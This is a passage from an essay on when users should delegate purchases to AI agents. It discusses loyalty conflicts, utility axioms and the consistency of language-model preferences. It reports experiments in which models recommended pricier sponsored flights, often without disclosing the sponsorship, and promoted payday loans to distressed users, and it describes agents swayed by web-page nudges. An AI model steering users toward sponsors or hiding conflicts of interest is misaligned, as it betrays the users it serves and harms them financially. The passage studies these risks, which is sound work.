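*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. An AI agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys it at $450 because the company that deployed the agent has a deal with that seller. Riedl and Desai call this the agentic loyalty problem. A human agent who did the same would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires agents to act for the principal's benefit. The law enforces this duty partly through financial penalties, which software cannot pay.

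The shopper should not delegate every decision to this agent, since the shopper and the agent disagree about these two offers. Whether to use it for this purchase depends on what the shopper would do without it. Suppose they would find the item at $460 after a search that takes $15 worth of their time. The agent then saves them $25, though an honest one would have saved them $50. If they could find the item at $430 with no effort, using the agent would cost them $20.

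The same reasoning applies to a year of purchases. Suppose the agent saves the shopper $15 worth of searching on each purchase, and a deal adds $25 to the price. If deals affect 40% of purchases, they cost the shopper an average of $10 per purchase, so the agent is still worth using. It stops being worth using when deals affect more than 60%. The shopper needs a reasonable estimate of how common deals are, but doesn't need to know which purchases they affect.

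A user can get part of that estimate from experience. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a user who faces many similar decisions could alternate between deciding and delegating, and gradually favour whichever works better. This is less suitable when a single mistake would be very damaging. The shopper could learn this way whether the agent saves money overall, but not how much the deals cost, because the bills do not show the $425 offer.

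Experiments suggest that sponsorship deals could affect many purchases. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants, with instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favour sponsoring airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight in more than half of trials, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models often failed to disclose the sponsorship, so a user might not know to weigh the conflict of interest.

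*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The sponsored flights cost $1,200–1,500 and the others $500–700. At the midpoints of these ranges, a user who always followed the recommendation would overpay by an average of about $350 per booking without the table and $7.50 with it. A user who asks for the table delegates less, because the agent gathers the prices but the user can compare them.

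A comparison table can mislead users if it leaves out features they value. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks mainly about a feature on which the sponsored product excels. The user answers truthfully but never mentions another feature they value more. A recommender that faithfully follows those answers can then choose the wrong product, even if it has no information about the sponsorship.

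Maier and colleagues also told the models to promote payday lenders, then had a user describe financial distress. The open-weight models promoted such a loan in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. A shopper might reasonably accept an agent that overpays by $25 for household goods, but the same bias toward sponsors could do far more damage if the agent can also arrange credit. Limiting the agent to purchases under $500 would remove that risk and keep most of the benefit.

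### If the agent does not maximise expected utility

These theorems assume that both the user and the agent maximise expected utility. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists the four axioms that together imply this:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: its preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: a small enough change in the probabilities never reverses a strict preference.
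- Independence: its preference between two gambles depends only on where they differ.

The evidence on whether language models behave this way is mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a utility ranking to some of the choices of seven models and used it to predict others, with an average accuracy of 94.4%. But these were stated choices between outcomes, and the paper reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behaviour. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that circular preferences were rare, but that adding an option could change how the models ranked the others, and that the order of nearly identical options affected which one they chose.

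The framework could easily include random error around a single ranking, but such error doesn't explain all the inconsistencies. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, random error of the usual kind implies that it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this rule in every model tested. On moral questions, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that five models' choices fitted a single ranking of principles in 36 of 60 sets of cases, and no model's choices did so in all 12 of its sets.

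The way a web page presents its options can also steer agents that act on websites. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that agents built on six leading models were highly susceptible to nudges designed for people. More reasoning changed which nudges worked but did not remove the effect.

Herrmann and colleagues accept that their assumption rarely holds in practice, for people or for neural networks, but they defend it. First, the theory describes how a rational user would delegate, which can guide users who fall short of that standard. Second, if delegating everything requires near-perfect agreement even with a rational, transparent agent, delegating everything to an opaque and inconsistent one should be even harder to justify.

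The second argument is convincing for unlimited delegation. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Any user who strictly ranks the three disagrees with at least one of those choices and would not delegate it. An inconsistent agent therefore cannot meet the condition for delegating everything.

For limited delegation, the assumption matters less than Herrmann and colleagues' defence of it implies. Their measure of expected loss depends only on which gambles the agent accepts, so a user can calculate it from the agent's record without attributing a utility function to the agent. But that record is difficult to apply to new problems. A shopping agent that tends to pick the first offer on a page would save its user money on a site that lists the cheapest offer first and waste it on a site that lists sponsored offers first, even if the prices were identical. To score such an agent,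 the user needs a distribution of problems that specifies how each site presents its offers.
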